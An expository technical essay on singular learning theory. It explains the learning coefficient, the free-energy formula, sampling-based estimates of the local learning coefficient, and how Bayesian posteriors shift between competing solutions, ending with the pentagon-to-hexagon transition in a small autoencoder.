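# Singular learning theory's accuracy–complexity tradeoff as a prediction of which solution a neural network learns

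## Competing solutions and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian inference in models, such as neural networks, where different parameter settings can give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe has developed it since about 2001 with tools from algebraic geometry. When parameter settings compete to explain the same data, the theory predicts which of them Bayesian inference favours by weighing how well each one fits against its learning coefficient, a geometric measure of complexity.

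Competition of this kind is common in machine learning. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one set of runs they changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The training loss fell to practically zero in most runs, so it was no basis for choosing among the resulting networks, but those trained at higher learning rates classified new photographs more accurately.

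Some vocabulary makes the puzzle precise. Write w for the full list of a network's parameters and p(y | x, w) for the probability that the network gives to answer y on input x. The training loss is

Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

the average over n training examples of minus the log-probability of the right answer. The population loss L(w) is the expected value of the same quantity over the distribution that the examples come from. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The training program starts from random parameters, computes the slope of the loss on a small batch of examples, takes a small step downhill and repeats. It ends at or near a local minimum, and such a minimum, or a small region around it, is what "solution" means here.

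Bayesian inference produces a probability distribution over parameter settings. It starts with a prior φ(w), a probability density that expresses what one assumes before seeing data, and multiplies it by exp(−nLₙ(w)), the probability that setting w gives to the data. Normalizing the product gives the posterior. Singular learning theory's theorems apply to the posterior and not to SGD, so separate evidence is needed to determine whether the two agree. If two solutions have the same minimum training loss, the exponential factor is equal at their minima, and their posterior probabilities then depend on how much of the parameter space around each one fits almost as well.

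### Why the parameter count is too high

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters, d. This works for regular models, in which every parameter setting gives a different distribution and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. The matrix measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. A model that fails either condition is singular.

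Neural networks fail both conditions. A hidden unit with the ReLU activation passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Dividing the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged, so each unit has a whole curve of equivalent settings. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights also preserves the function, but this only produces separate copies of a solution, not a continuous set of them. Redundant units also create singularities in the geometric sense. If a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value, and for many activation functions, if its incoming weights are zero, its outgoing weights can take any value. These two sets of equivalent settings cross, and the crossing is a singularity. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet,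 Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that in feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, penalizes a model with d parameters by (d/2) log n. This rule would almost never select a large network. But its derivation treats the posterior near its peak as a Gaussian, which is valid only for regular models. Murfet and colleagues point out that the correct penalty is λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient. When the model can represent the true distribution, λ is at most d/2 and can be far smaller. In the mildest singular case, only d′ of the d directions around a solution change the predictions, and λ = d′/2. So 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters, although it need not be a whole number.

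### Volume near a minimum

Take a local minimum w₀ of the population loss and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. Watanabe proved that, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive integer. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity.

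With one parameter and loss w², the loss stays below ε when |w| < √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the condition is |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the first interval has length 0.0002 and the second 0.02, a hundred times as long. A lower coefficient means that the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. In a regular model with d parameters, the loss near its minimum is quadratic in every direction. The low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose axes are all proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Therefore λ = d/2, and 2λ is the parameter count.

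The loss w₁²w₂² is zero on both coordinate axes, which together form a cross. Inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss points satisfy |w₁w₂| < √ε, and integration gives their area as 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). The second term dominates for small ε, so the exponent is 1/2, the same as for a single quadratic direction, and the extra logarithm makes the multiplicity m = 2. A straight valley with loss w₁² has low-loss area 4√ε on the same square, so at ε = 10⁻⁸ the cross has about ten times as much. A redundant hidden unit has the same geometry as the cross. Suppose a network computes a·tanh(bx) and the target is zero plus noise. Near the origin, its excess loss is close to a constant times a²b², so its learning coefficient is 1/2, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have 1.

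The general method is to change coordinates until the excess loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), while keeping track of the factor u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d) by which the change distorts volume. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ already has this form, with ratios 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for any analytic loss, but finding them is usually very hard.

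Specialists often define λ through an integral instead. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives a current version of this definition, in which λ is the smallest pole of a zeta function and m is the order of that pole. For example, integrating (w²)^(−z) from −1 to 1 gives 2/(1 − 2z), which has a simple pole at z = 1/2. For w₁²w₂², the integral is the square of that, so the pole stays at 1/2 and its order becomes 2.

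Lau and colleagues interpret the learning coefficient λ in bits. When m = 1, specifying the low-loss region takes about λ more bits each time an already small tolerance ε is halved. A solution with a low coefficient is simple in the sense that it needs a less exact description.

Watanabe's original learning coefficient describes a model over its entire parameter space. Comparing solutions requires a number for each one, so Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC), the exponent for a small ball around one minimum. Solutions with identical loss can have different LLCs. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero at every point on either axis. The LLC is 1/2 at (0, 0.5), near which the loss behaves like a multiple of w₁², and 1/4 at (0.5, 0), near which it behaves like a multiple of w₂⁴. The coefficient of the whole model is the smallest LLC among its global minima.

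### Exact values and bounds for networks

Such calculations are scarce for real architectures. The main success is Miki Aoyagi's complete formula, published in 2024, for deep linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices with no activation function between them. These networks can only compute linear functions at any depth, but their sets of optimal parameters are complicated enough to make them a serious test case.

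Several results from 2026 cover nonlinear networks. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the learning coefficient of networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. The formula holds at generic solutions, under some technical conditions. A hidden unit with w weights adds (w − 1)/2 to the coefficient, where the 1 is subtracted because the unit's weights can be rescaled along one direction without changing the network's output. The total stops growing once the network can express every quadratic function of its inputs. With 14 inputs and 7 outputs, each unit has 21 weights and adds 10 to the coefficient, up to a ceiling of 367.5. With 100 hidden units, such a network has 2,100 weights, so d/2 would be 1,050.

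The local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, can be much further below half the parameter count at solutions with redundant units. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound on the LLC at these solutions. For example, suppose a network has one input, one output and 100 hidden tanh units, and the true function is zero everywhere. The orders of the nonzero derivatives of tanh at zero are 1, 3, 5 and so on, and 2λ is at most the number of these that can be added, starting from the smallest, before the total exceeds 100, the number of incoming weights. The first ten add up to exactly 100, so λ is at most 5, while half the parameter count is 100. The bound agrees with the exact values known from earlier work when there is a single input, but it can be too high when there are two or more.

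*A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) bounds the learning coefficient of very wide networks. With M inputs and H hidden units, the bound grows as H^(M/(M+1)), more slowly than the number of units. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give the first algorithm that computes exact local values for essentially any two-parameter polynomial model. They also found that the coefficient falls as layers are added in some small polynomial networks that reuse the same weights in every layer. The algorithm doesn't extend to networks of practical size, such as transformers, so their LLC has to be estimated by sampling.

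### How it differs from flatness

An older idea in machine learning links good generalization to flat minima, usually defined as those where the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has small eigenvalues. Flatness overlaps with the LLC because both concern the amount of low-loss volume around a solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that V(ε) at a nondegenerate minimum is proportional to |det H|^(−1/2) ε^(d/2). Curvature affects only the constant in front, and the exponent is d/2 for every such minimum. At a degenerate minimum, the determinant is zero and the formula no longer applies.

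The Hessian does not capture the order of the degeneracy. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have second derivative zero at their minimum, but their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6. Counting the nonzero eigenvalues does not recover the effective number of parameters, 2λ, either. At the centre of the cross w₁²w₂² the whole Hessian is zero, which would suggest no effective parameters, but 2λ = 1. Ignoring the degeneracy can also make predictions worse in practice. When Murfet and colleagues approximated the posterior of small networks by a Gaussian built from the Hessian, the prediction error was at least ten times that of their other approximations.

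The Hessian also depends on the units in which the parameters are written. If u = w/10, the loss w² becomes 100u², and the second derivative rises from 2 to 200 while the exponent stays at 1/2. Rescaling a ReLU unit has the same effect on a network without changing its outputs, and Dinh and colleagues used this in 2017 to undermine several measures of flatness. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC is unaffected by a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. Near the solution, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which does not affect the exponent. The result can fail if the inverse is not smooth. Substituting w = u³, for example, turns w² into u⁶, and with a prior that is flat in u the coefficient drops from 1/2 to 1/6. The way an architecture is parameterized therefore affects which solutions are simple under the theory.

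### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

The estimator in general use, also due to Lau and colleagues, is

λ̂ = nβ ( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀) ).

Here w₀ is the trained network, n is the number of examples, and E is an average over parameters w sampled near w₀ with density proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²). The inverse temperature β, in theory 1/log n, reduces the weight of the data so that the samples can include parameters with slightly higher loss than w₀. The γ term keeps the samples near w₀. The bracket is the average rise in loss under this random perturbation, and the factor nβ converts that rise into an exponent. If the volume of parameters with excess loss below s grows as s^λ, then the excess loss of a sample has density proportional to s^(λ−1) exp(−nβs), and its mean is exactly λ/(nβ).

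The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step. A run starts at w₀, and each step moves w by (η/2)(−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w₀ − w)) plus noise of variance η, where η is the step size and the gradient comes from a small batch of data. Researchers run SGLD for thousands of steps, discard the early ones, and average the loss over the rest.

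LLC estimates can be checked against known values in deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues randomly generated more than 500 of these networks, with roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters, and the estimates followed Aoyagi's formula across the whole range, including at minima found by SGD. The test was flawed because the formula gives the smallest LLC in the model, and a randomly chosen solution may have a larger one. Hitchcock and Hoogland avoided this problem by constructing solutions whose own LLC they could calculate. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate ones. On networks with 10 million parameters, its average estimate could be right only at step sizes where a significant share of the runs diverged. A variant that adapts the step size for each parameter was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked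 solutions by LLC more accurately. No theorem guarantees that any of these samplers converges on such a landscape, and the usual proofs rely on assumptions that deep linear networks violate.

For nonlinear networks the support is indirect. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full data at each step, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units. The two samplers agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000. Furman and Lau also rescaled a ReLU network's layers over eight orders of magnitude and saw no change in the estimate, though only after adjusting the sampler by hand to match each rescaling. Both tests check consistency, and a consistent estimate can still be wrong. This is why Lau and colleagues compare their ResNet18 estimates only between runs that use the same sampler settings.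 In those comparisons, higher learning rates clearly went with lower estimated LLCs and better performance on new photographs in the CIFAR10 networks.

The estimate depends heavily on the sampling settings. If the step size is too small, the samples have not spread out when the run ends and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the run diverges. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates the bias for the loss w², where the true value is 0.5. One step size gives 0.526, and doubling it gives 0.556. In practice, researchers look for a range of settings where the estimate no longer depends on the step size. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes choosing from such a range after a sweep over step sizes and temperatures on a few training runs.

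Temperature determines how fine a structure the estimate can detect. Consider the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w². Its learning coefficient is 1/2, because the quadratic term is the larger one close enough to zero. At nβ = 1,000, however, the samples spread so far from zero that the quartic term dominates, and the estimator returns about 1/4. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, argue that something similar happens in language models. Under their assumptions, the estimate reflects only patterns in the data above a certain size. It is then the coefficient of a coarser problem than the one the network was trained on, and it may well be more useful than the exact coefficient.

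High multiplicity slows the estimate's convergence further. For the cross w₁²w₂², Cai calculates that perfect sampling at nβ = 10,000 would give 0.43. The correction depends on the temperature and on the radius within which the spring holds the samples, and it shrinks only logarithmically. By Cai's formula, getting to 0.49 at the same radius would take an nβ of about 10⁴¹. The spring's strength also needs care, because too strong a spring masks the shape of the loss, while too weak a spring may let the samples drift to a region with lower loss than w₀, which can make the estimate negative.

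Negative values also appear when w₀ is not a minimum, as is common partway through training. Cai shows that on a plain slope with gradient g, the formula returns −(nβ)²h²‖g‖², where h is the radius of the spring. This value depends on the slope and the sampler's settings, not on degeneracy. In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, the average estimate was about −3,161 after the first pass through the data and became positive only between the eighth and ninth passes. Chen and Murfet give some reason to trust estimates at later checkpoints, since a network that has not quite reached a minimum of the true problem may already be at a minimum of the coarser problem that the sampler responds to. LLC estimates are therefore easier to trust late in training than in the first steps, when the loss is still falling fast.

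## The free-energy formula and its predictions

A solution's posterior probability depends on the total weight of the region around it. For a region W of parameter space, that weight before normalization is

Zₙ(W) = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over W,

and the region's free energy is Fₙ(W) = −log Zₙ(W). The name comes from statistical mechanics, where the energy of a physical state takes the place of nLₙ(w). Low free energy means high posterior probability, and a difference of 1 in free energy is a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability.

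The central theorem of singular learning theory describes how the free energy grows with the number of examples. In the form that Watanabe (2012) gives in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, it reads

Fₙ = nLₙ(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

Here w\* is a minimum of the population loss in the region, λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity there, and O_p(1) is a random remainder whose size does not grow with n. The first term measures how badly w\* fits the data, and the second measures its complexity. Most of the theory's predictions follow from the difference in how fast these two terms grow. The first grows in proportion to n, while the second grows with log n, which only doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 as n goes from 100 to 10,000.

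### Why the penalty is λ log n

The excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − L(w\*). If we assume for now that the training loss equals the population loss, the factor exp(−nL(w\*)) comes out of the integral and produces the first term of the formula. The remaining factor is the integral of exp(−nK(w)) φ(w). The exponential is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above 1/n, so the integral is roughly the volume of parameters with excess loss below 1/n. By the volume law, this volume, V(1/n), is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and minus the logarithm of that expression is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

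The exact calculation sorts parameters by their excess loss s. When m = 1, the amount of prior weight at excess loss s is proportional to s^(λ−1), and substituting t = ns gives

∫ exp(−ns) s^(λ−1) ds = n^(−λ) ∫ exp(−t) t^(λ−1) dt.

As n grows, the integral on the right approaches a constant, so the result scales as n^(−λ). For w between −1 and 1, the result is 1.77 n^(−1/2) for the loss w² and 1.81 n^(−1/4) for the loss w⁴.

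Replacing the training loss with the population loss needs justification because the exponent multiplies any difference between them by n. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows that the excess training loss, multiplied by n, equals nK − √(nK) ξₙ, where ξₙ is a random function whose typical size does not grow with n. In terms of t, this is t − √t ξₙ. Sampling noise therefore multiplies the integral by a random factor without changing the power of n, so it affects only the O_p(1) remainder. However, ξₙ takes the undefined form 0/0 wherever K = 0, which includes the singularities. Hironaka's change of coordinates, which makes the volume calculable, also removes this problem.

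### Comparison with the Bayesian information criterion

In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n. The criterion uses ŵ, the parameter that minimizes the training loss, where the general formula uses w\*, but in a regular model this substitution changes the total only by a bounded amount.

In a regular model, every region has the same complexity coefficient, d/2, so the complexity terms cancel when regions are compared. In a singular model, the learning coefficient varies from region to region, so the posterior of a single network involves a tradeoff between fit and complexity, like the one statisticians use to compare separate models. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) call this internal model selection in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*.

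Applying the formula requires λ, which depends on the unknown distribution behind the data. Watanabe's 2012 paper avoids needing λ by raising the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1. The free energy is then zero at β = 0 and Fₙ at β = 1, and its slope at any β is the average of nLₙ(w) over the corresponding posterior. By the mean value theorem, the slope equals Fₙ exactly at some intermediate β, which Watanabe proves approaches 1/log n. The LLC estimator takes its temperature from this result. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) gives the approximation's error as order √log n for singular models. A rival criterion has bounded error, but only works for models whose λ and m are already known.

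### Odds between two solutions

To compare solutions, Chen and colleagues divide the parameter space into regions, each with its own lowest point, and apply the formula to every region separately. Take two such regions, A and B, and write ΔL = L(B) − L(A) and Δλ = λ(B) − λ(A) for the differences in population loss and learning coefficient at their lowest points. The ratio of their posterior probabilities is exp(Fₙ(B) − Fₙ(A)), so

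log (odds of A over B) ≈ n ΔL + Δλ log n,

leaving out the log log n terms, the constants and the sampling noise. A positive value favours A. In what follows A is the simpler solution, so Δλ is positive.

People often summarize the theory by saying that the posterior prefers simple solutions, but this conflates two predictions. More data strengthens the preference for simplicity in one and weakens it in the other.

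If two solutions have equal loss (ΔL = 0), the odds in favour of the simpler one are n^Δλ, which grows without limit as n increases. For Δλ = 1.5, ignoring constant factors, the odds are 1,000 to 1 at n = 100 and 1,000,000 to 1 at n = 10,000. Furman and Lau describe the learning coefficient as the rate at which additional data rule out parameters, which explains this growth. Each doubling of the data multiplies a region's weight by 2^(−λ), apart from a factor that both regions share. With coefficients of 10 and 11.5, the multipliers are 1/1,024 and about 1/2,900, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 2.8.

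The strength of the preference depends heavily on Δλ. A gap of 10, which is modest for a network with thousands of parameters, gives odds of 10⁴⁰ at n = 10,000. The values of λ for the losses w⁴ and w² differ by only 1/4, and the integrals above give odds of about 10 to 1 at the same sample size. If the coefficients are equal and only the multiplicities differ, the preference is weaker still. On the square used earlier, the cross w₁²w₂² has 3.3 times the weight of the straight valley w₁² at n = 100 and 5.6 times at n = 10,000.

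**Unequal loss.** Now suppose the simpler solution fits less well, so that ΔL is negative. The term n ΔL grows faster than Δλ log n, so with enough data the more accurate solution wins however complex it is. The simpler one can win only below a critical sample size, where the two terms balance:

n / log n = Δλ / |ΔL|.

As an invented example, suppose solution A has λ = 5 and a population loss of 0.31, while solution B has λ = 8 and a loss of 0.30. Their free energies are equal when n/log n = 3/0.01 = 300, which gives n of about 2,325.

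| Examples n | Accuracy term n ΔL | Complexity term Δλ log n | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −3 | 17.1 | 1.3 million to 1 for A |
| 1,000 | −10 | 20.7 | 45,000 to 1 for A |
| 2,000 | −20 | 22.8 | 16 to 1 for A |
| 2,325 | −23.3 | 23.3 | even |
| 3,000 | −30 | 24.0 | 400 to 1 for B |
| 5,000 | −50 | 25.6 | 41 billion to 1 for B |

Extra data raise the odds for A, the simpler but less accurate solution, until n = Δλ/|ΔL| = 300, and lower them after that. The changeover from A to B is abrupt, with the odds going from 11 to 1 for A at about 2,050 examples to 11 to 1 for B at about 2,600. Such a shift of most of the posterior from one region to another is a Bayesian phase transition.

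By the same arithmetic, the equal-loss prediction is a fair guide only when the gap between the two losses is much smaller than Δλ log n / n. With Δλ = 3 and 10,000 examples, that threshold is about 0.003, and it shrinks as n grows. A gap of 0.0001 would be invisible on most training curves, yet it gives the more complex solution the higher posterior probability once n passes around 386,000.

Chen and colleagues also show that, ignoring constants, each transition in a sequence must reduce the loss by less per unit of added λ than the one before it. Suppose the example also has a solution C with λ = 12 and a loss of 0.299. Moving from B to C adds 4 to λ and reduces the loss by 0.001, so Δλ/|ΔL| is 4,000 and the posterior moves to C at about 42,600 examples. If C had a loss of 0.28 instead, it would overtake A before B did, and B would never hold most of the posterior. On a plot of loss against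 learning coefficient, the solutions that successively hold most of the posterior therefore lie on a curve that flattens to the right.

### Constants at small sample sizes

Keeping the lower-order terms introduces a constant Δc into the log-odds, and the condition for even odds becomes n ΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0. This constant favours a region that contains more prior probability or has less curvature in the directions that affect the loss. A solution with a hundred symmetric copies gains log 100 ≈ 4.6 in log-odds over a solution with one. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation σ, it adds ‖w‖²/(2σ²) to the free energy of a solution at w, which penalises large weights regardless of degeneracy.

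In the invented example, let σ = 1 and let the squared length of the weight vector be 10 at A and 16 at B. Then Δc = 3, and the critical sample size rises from 2,325 to about 2,670. For one transition in their small autoencoder, Chen and colleagues found that including the prior's contribution raised the predicted sample size by a similar proportion, from 327 to 380. They also warn that the constant and lower-order terms are poorly understood in general, and their calculation assumes that the prior makes the leading contribution.

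Constants are most likely to upset equal-loss predictions when Δλ is small. If Δλ = 0.5 and the constant favours the more complex solution by 5, the log-odds for the simpler solution are 0.5 log n − 5, so it is less probable until n reaches e¹⁰, about 22,000. An experiment with 5,000 examples would find that the posterior favours the more complex solution, but this would not contradict the theorem, which is asymptotic.

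The prior can also change the coefficient λ. All the examples so far assume a prior that is positive at the solution. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it is zero at singularities. Watanabe notes in the 2022 review that with this prior, λ is at least d/2 in singular models, and the advantage of degenerate solutions disappears. The prediction that degenerate solutions are favored therefore depends on both the network's geometry and a prior that is positive at those solutions.

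### Conditions on the theorem

The theorem assumes that the parameters lie in a bounded set, that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that the log-likelihood ratio is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Networks with ReLU units violate the last assumption because the activation has a corner at zero. Averaging over the inputs can still make the loss analytic near many solutions, but Chen and colleagues report that in their autoencoder it is not analytic at some of them. The introductory essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* treats the issue as unimportant. A reader commented there that replacing ReLU with a smooth activation such as GELU restores analyticity but probably makes the learning coefficient harder to compute. That seems right, and it is more a difficulty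 for calculation than a reason to expect different behaviour.

Relatively finite variance is a less familiar condition, but it matters more for comparing solutions. Let f(x, w) be the log of the probability that w\* gives to an example x divided by the probability that w gives to it. The mean of f is the excess loss K(w). The condition requires the mean of f² to be at most some constant times the mean of f, so wherever the excess loss is small, w and w\* also differ little on individual examples. This holds whenever the model can represent the true distribution, and in every regular case.

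It fails if two solutions have the same population loss but make different predictions, because the mean of f between them is then zero while the mean of f² is positive. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) gives a simple example. The true function is a symmetric bump with a flat top and sloping sides, and the model is a single sigmoid curve, which can rise or fall but not both. One of the two best fits follows the left slope and misses the right one, and the other is its mirror image. The paper proves that the average free energy in such cases contains a term −μ√n, with μ positive, which grows faster in magnitude than log n.

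The new term comes from sampling variation. The difference in total log-likelihood between the two fits is a sum of n independent amounts with mean zero, so it typically grows in proportion to √n. If the standard deviation per example is 0.5, the sum is typically around 50 at n = 10,000, whereas a gap of 1.5 in the learning coefficient contributes only 13.8. Most of the posterior then goes to whichever solution happens to fit the sample better. The equal-loss prediction is therefore reliable only for solutions that agree on essentially every input the data distribution produces. Such solutions can still disagree on other kinds of input, which is when the choice between them matters most.

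Sampling noise also makes the critical sample size at unequal loss vary between datasets. In the invented example, suppose the log-likelihood ratio between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.14 per example, roughly what a loss gap of 0.01 implies if B is exactly right. Over 2,325 examples, the total then has a standard deviation of about 6.8. The log-odds fall by 0.0087 per example near the crossing, so a variation of this size moves the crossing by nearly 800 examples in either direction. A test of a predicted critical sample size should therefore average over several datasets.

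The last condition is that n goes to infinity while the model stays fixed, whereas a modern network may have more parameters than training examples. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, say that most existing results therefore do not directly apply to overparameterized models. They prove upper bounds on the average excess loss over the posterior that hold at finite n and depend on λ, and apply them to ReLU networks and to filling in the missing entries of a matrix. These bounds support λ as a measure of complexity at realistic sample sizes, but they do not determine which of two regions holds more of the posterior.

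A comment on the post *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* separates the idealization of averaging the loss over possible datasets from that of letting the amount of data go to infinity so that λ dominates. A theory could keep the first and drop the second. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that a theory must do this for a network trained on modular addition with a squared-error loss. It cites an analysis by mean-field theory, a method from physics for systems with many interacting parts, in which no basin controls the free energy in the relevant range. The posterior is then still well defined, but adding up λ log n terms for separate minima is the wrong way to calculate it.

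### Why memorization does not fit the formula

A network can also reach a training loss near zero by memorizing, that is, by storing the answer to each training example separately. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) includes such a network in the equal-loss comparison, with a high λ for the memorizing solution and a low one for the general solution. Its task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by p. The paper takes the memorizing solution's training loss as zero and its free energy as proportional to p² log n, where p² is the number of possible input pairs.

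The theorem does not support this step, because it requires w\* to be a minimum of the population loss. With p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs, and a network that has stored the answers to 3,000 of them and guesses on the rest has a high population loss. It is generally not even at a local minimum, since some small change to its weights would improve the guesses, so it has no learning coefficient. Its weights also depend on which pairs are in the sample, and they change as n grows because there are more answers to store. Only a network that has stored the complete table is a fixed minimum to which the formula applies.

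Ordinary overfitting is much milder than memorization, where the network's population loss exceeds the minimum by an amount that doesn't shrink like 1/n. Watanabe shows that, under certain conditions, the setting with the lowest training loss beats w\* on the training data by a random amount of order 1/n and is worse than w\* on the population by the same amount. Multiplied by n, this amount is bounded, so the O_p(1) remainder can absorb it.

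As a rough model of memorization, suppose that part of the prior is spread evenly over all ways of assigning one of 97 answers to each input. Each new training example rules out all but 1/97 of the parameters that fitted the earlier ones, so the free energy of this part grows by log 97 ≈ 4.6 per example, reaching about 4.6n after n examples. A general solution with zero loss has free energy λ log n, which grows by only about λ/n per example. If λ were 500, memorizing parameters would hold more of the posterior than the general solution up to about 720 examples, and less after that.

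The formula with fixed coefficients cannot produce this switch. Chen and colleagues point out that if one solution has a lower loss, a lower learning coefficient and a lower constant term than another, it has the lower free energy at every sample size, so no transition to the other can occur. A generalizing solution has a lower loss and a lower learning coefficient than a memorizing one. A Bayesian transition from memorizing to generalizing as data are added therefore requires either a constant term that favours memorizing or a complexity term that grows with the number of examples to be memorized. Cullen and colleagues also rank memorizing and generalizing basins by their LLCs, but they use the ranking only to identify which basin the posterior favours. They attribute the timing of the switch during training to optimization dynamics.

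## A small autoencoder whose polygons replace one another as data grow

A direct test of the free-energy formula needs a network small enough for exact calculation. Chen and colleagues chose the Toy Model of Superposition, an autoencoder with 18 parameters that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, and this one compresses six numbers into a layer of two units. Chen and colleagues derived its population loss in closed form, calculated the learning coefficients of its main solutions, and sampled the posterior to find which solution had the most probability at each sample size.

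### Why the solutions are polygons

Each input is a list of six numbers, called features, and only one of them is nonzero. That one is equally likely to be any of the six, and its value μ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a matrix with two rows and six columns and b is a list of six biases. Multiplying by W reduces the six numbers to two, and multiplying by the transpose Wᵀ turns the two back into six. The loss is the expected squared distance between x and f(x).

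Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. When feature i has the value μ, output j is ReLU(μ Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ), which should be μ for j = i and zero for every other j. Because the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, two features with zero biases don't interfere if their arrows are at least 90 degrees apart. At most four arrows fit in a plane this way. Four arrows of length 1 that point to the corners of a square reconstruct four features perfectly and leave out the other two. Each omitted feature is active one time in six, with a mean square of 1/3 when active, so it adds 1/18 to the loss, and the square's total loss is about 0.111.

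With five arrows, neighbours are only 72 degrees apart, so some interference is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues' pentagon has arrows of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28. The negative bias keeps a neighbour's output at zero until μ exceeds about 0.67, but it also keeps the correct output at zero when μ is below 0.21. The five represented features together contribute only 0.013 to the loss, while the sixth, which the pentagon leaves out, contributes 0.056. The hexagon has longer arrows and biases of −0.62. Its error on each feature is about three times the pentagon's error on a represented feature, but its total loss is lower because it represents all six.

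Chen and colleagues proved that these regular polygons are critical points, where the loss has zero slope in every direction. They catalogued 18 families of critical points for six features, including variants with unusual biases. In one variant, 5⁺, the feature without a corner has a bias of 1/12, its average value, and the network outputs that value for it on every input.

| Solution | Treatment of the sixth feature | λ | Population loss |
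|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (5) | ignored | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a constant (5⁺) | constant output of 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon (6) | own corner | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

These learning coefficients can be found by counting directions, because all three solutions belong to the mildest singular case, in which λ is half the number of directions that change the loss. Rotating all six arrows together never changes the function, so at most 17 of the 18 directions can change the loss. At the hexagon all 17 do, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can vary freely as long as the arrow stays short and the bias stays far enough below zero. That leaves 14 directions that change the loss, so λ = 14/2 = 7. At 5⁺ these three parameters are fixed, because the arrow must have length zero and the bias must be exactly 1/12, so λ is again 8.5.

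### The switch from pentagon to hexagon

The pentagon is simpler and the hexagon more accurate, so the theory predicts that the posterior moves from one to the other as data accumulate. The loss gap is 0.02055 and the gap in λ is 1.5. With the two leading terms alone, the free energies are equal when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n,

which gives a critical sample size of about 445.

Chen and colleagues predicted a crossing at about 600 because they also included the prior, a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The prior adds 3.62 to the pentagon's free energy and 6.38 to the hexagon's, because the hexagon's arrows and biases are larger. The difference of 2.75 favours the pentagon and moves the crossing to 601.

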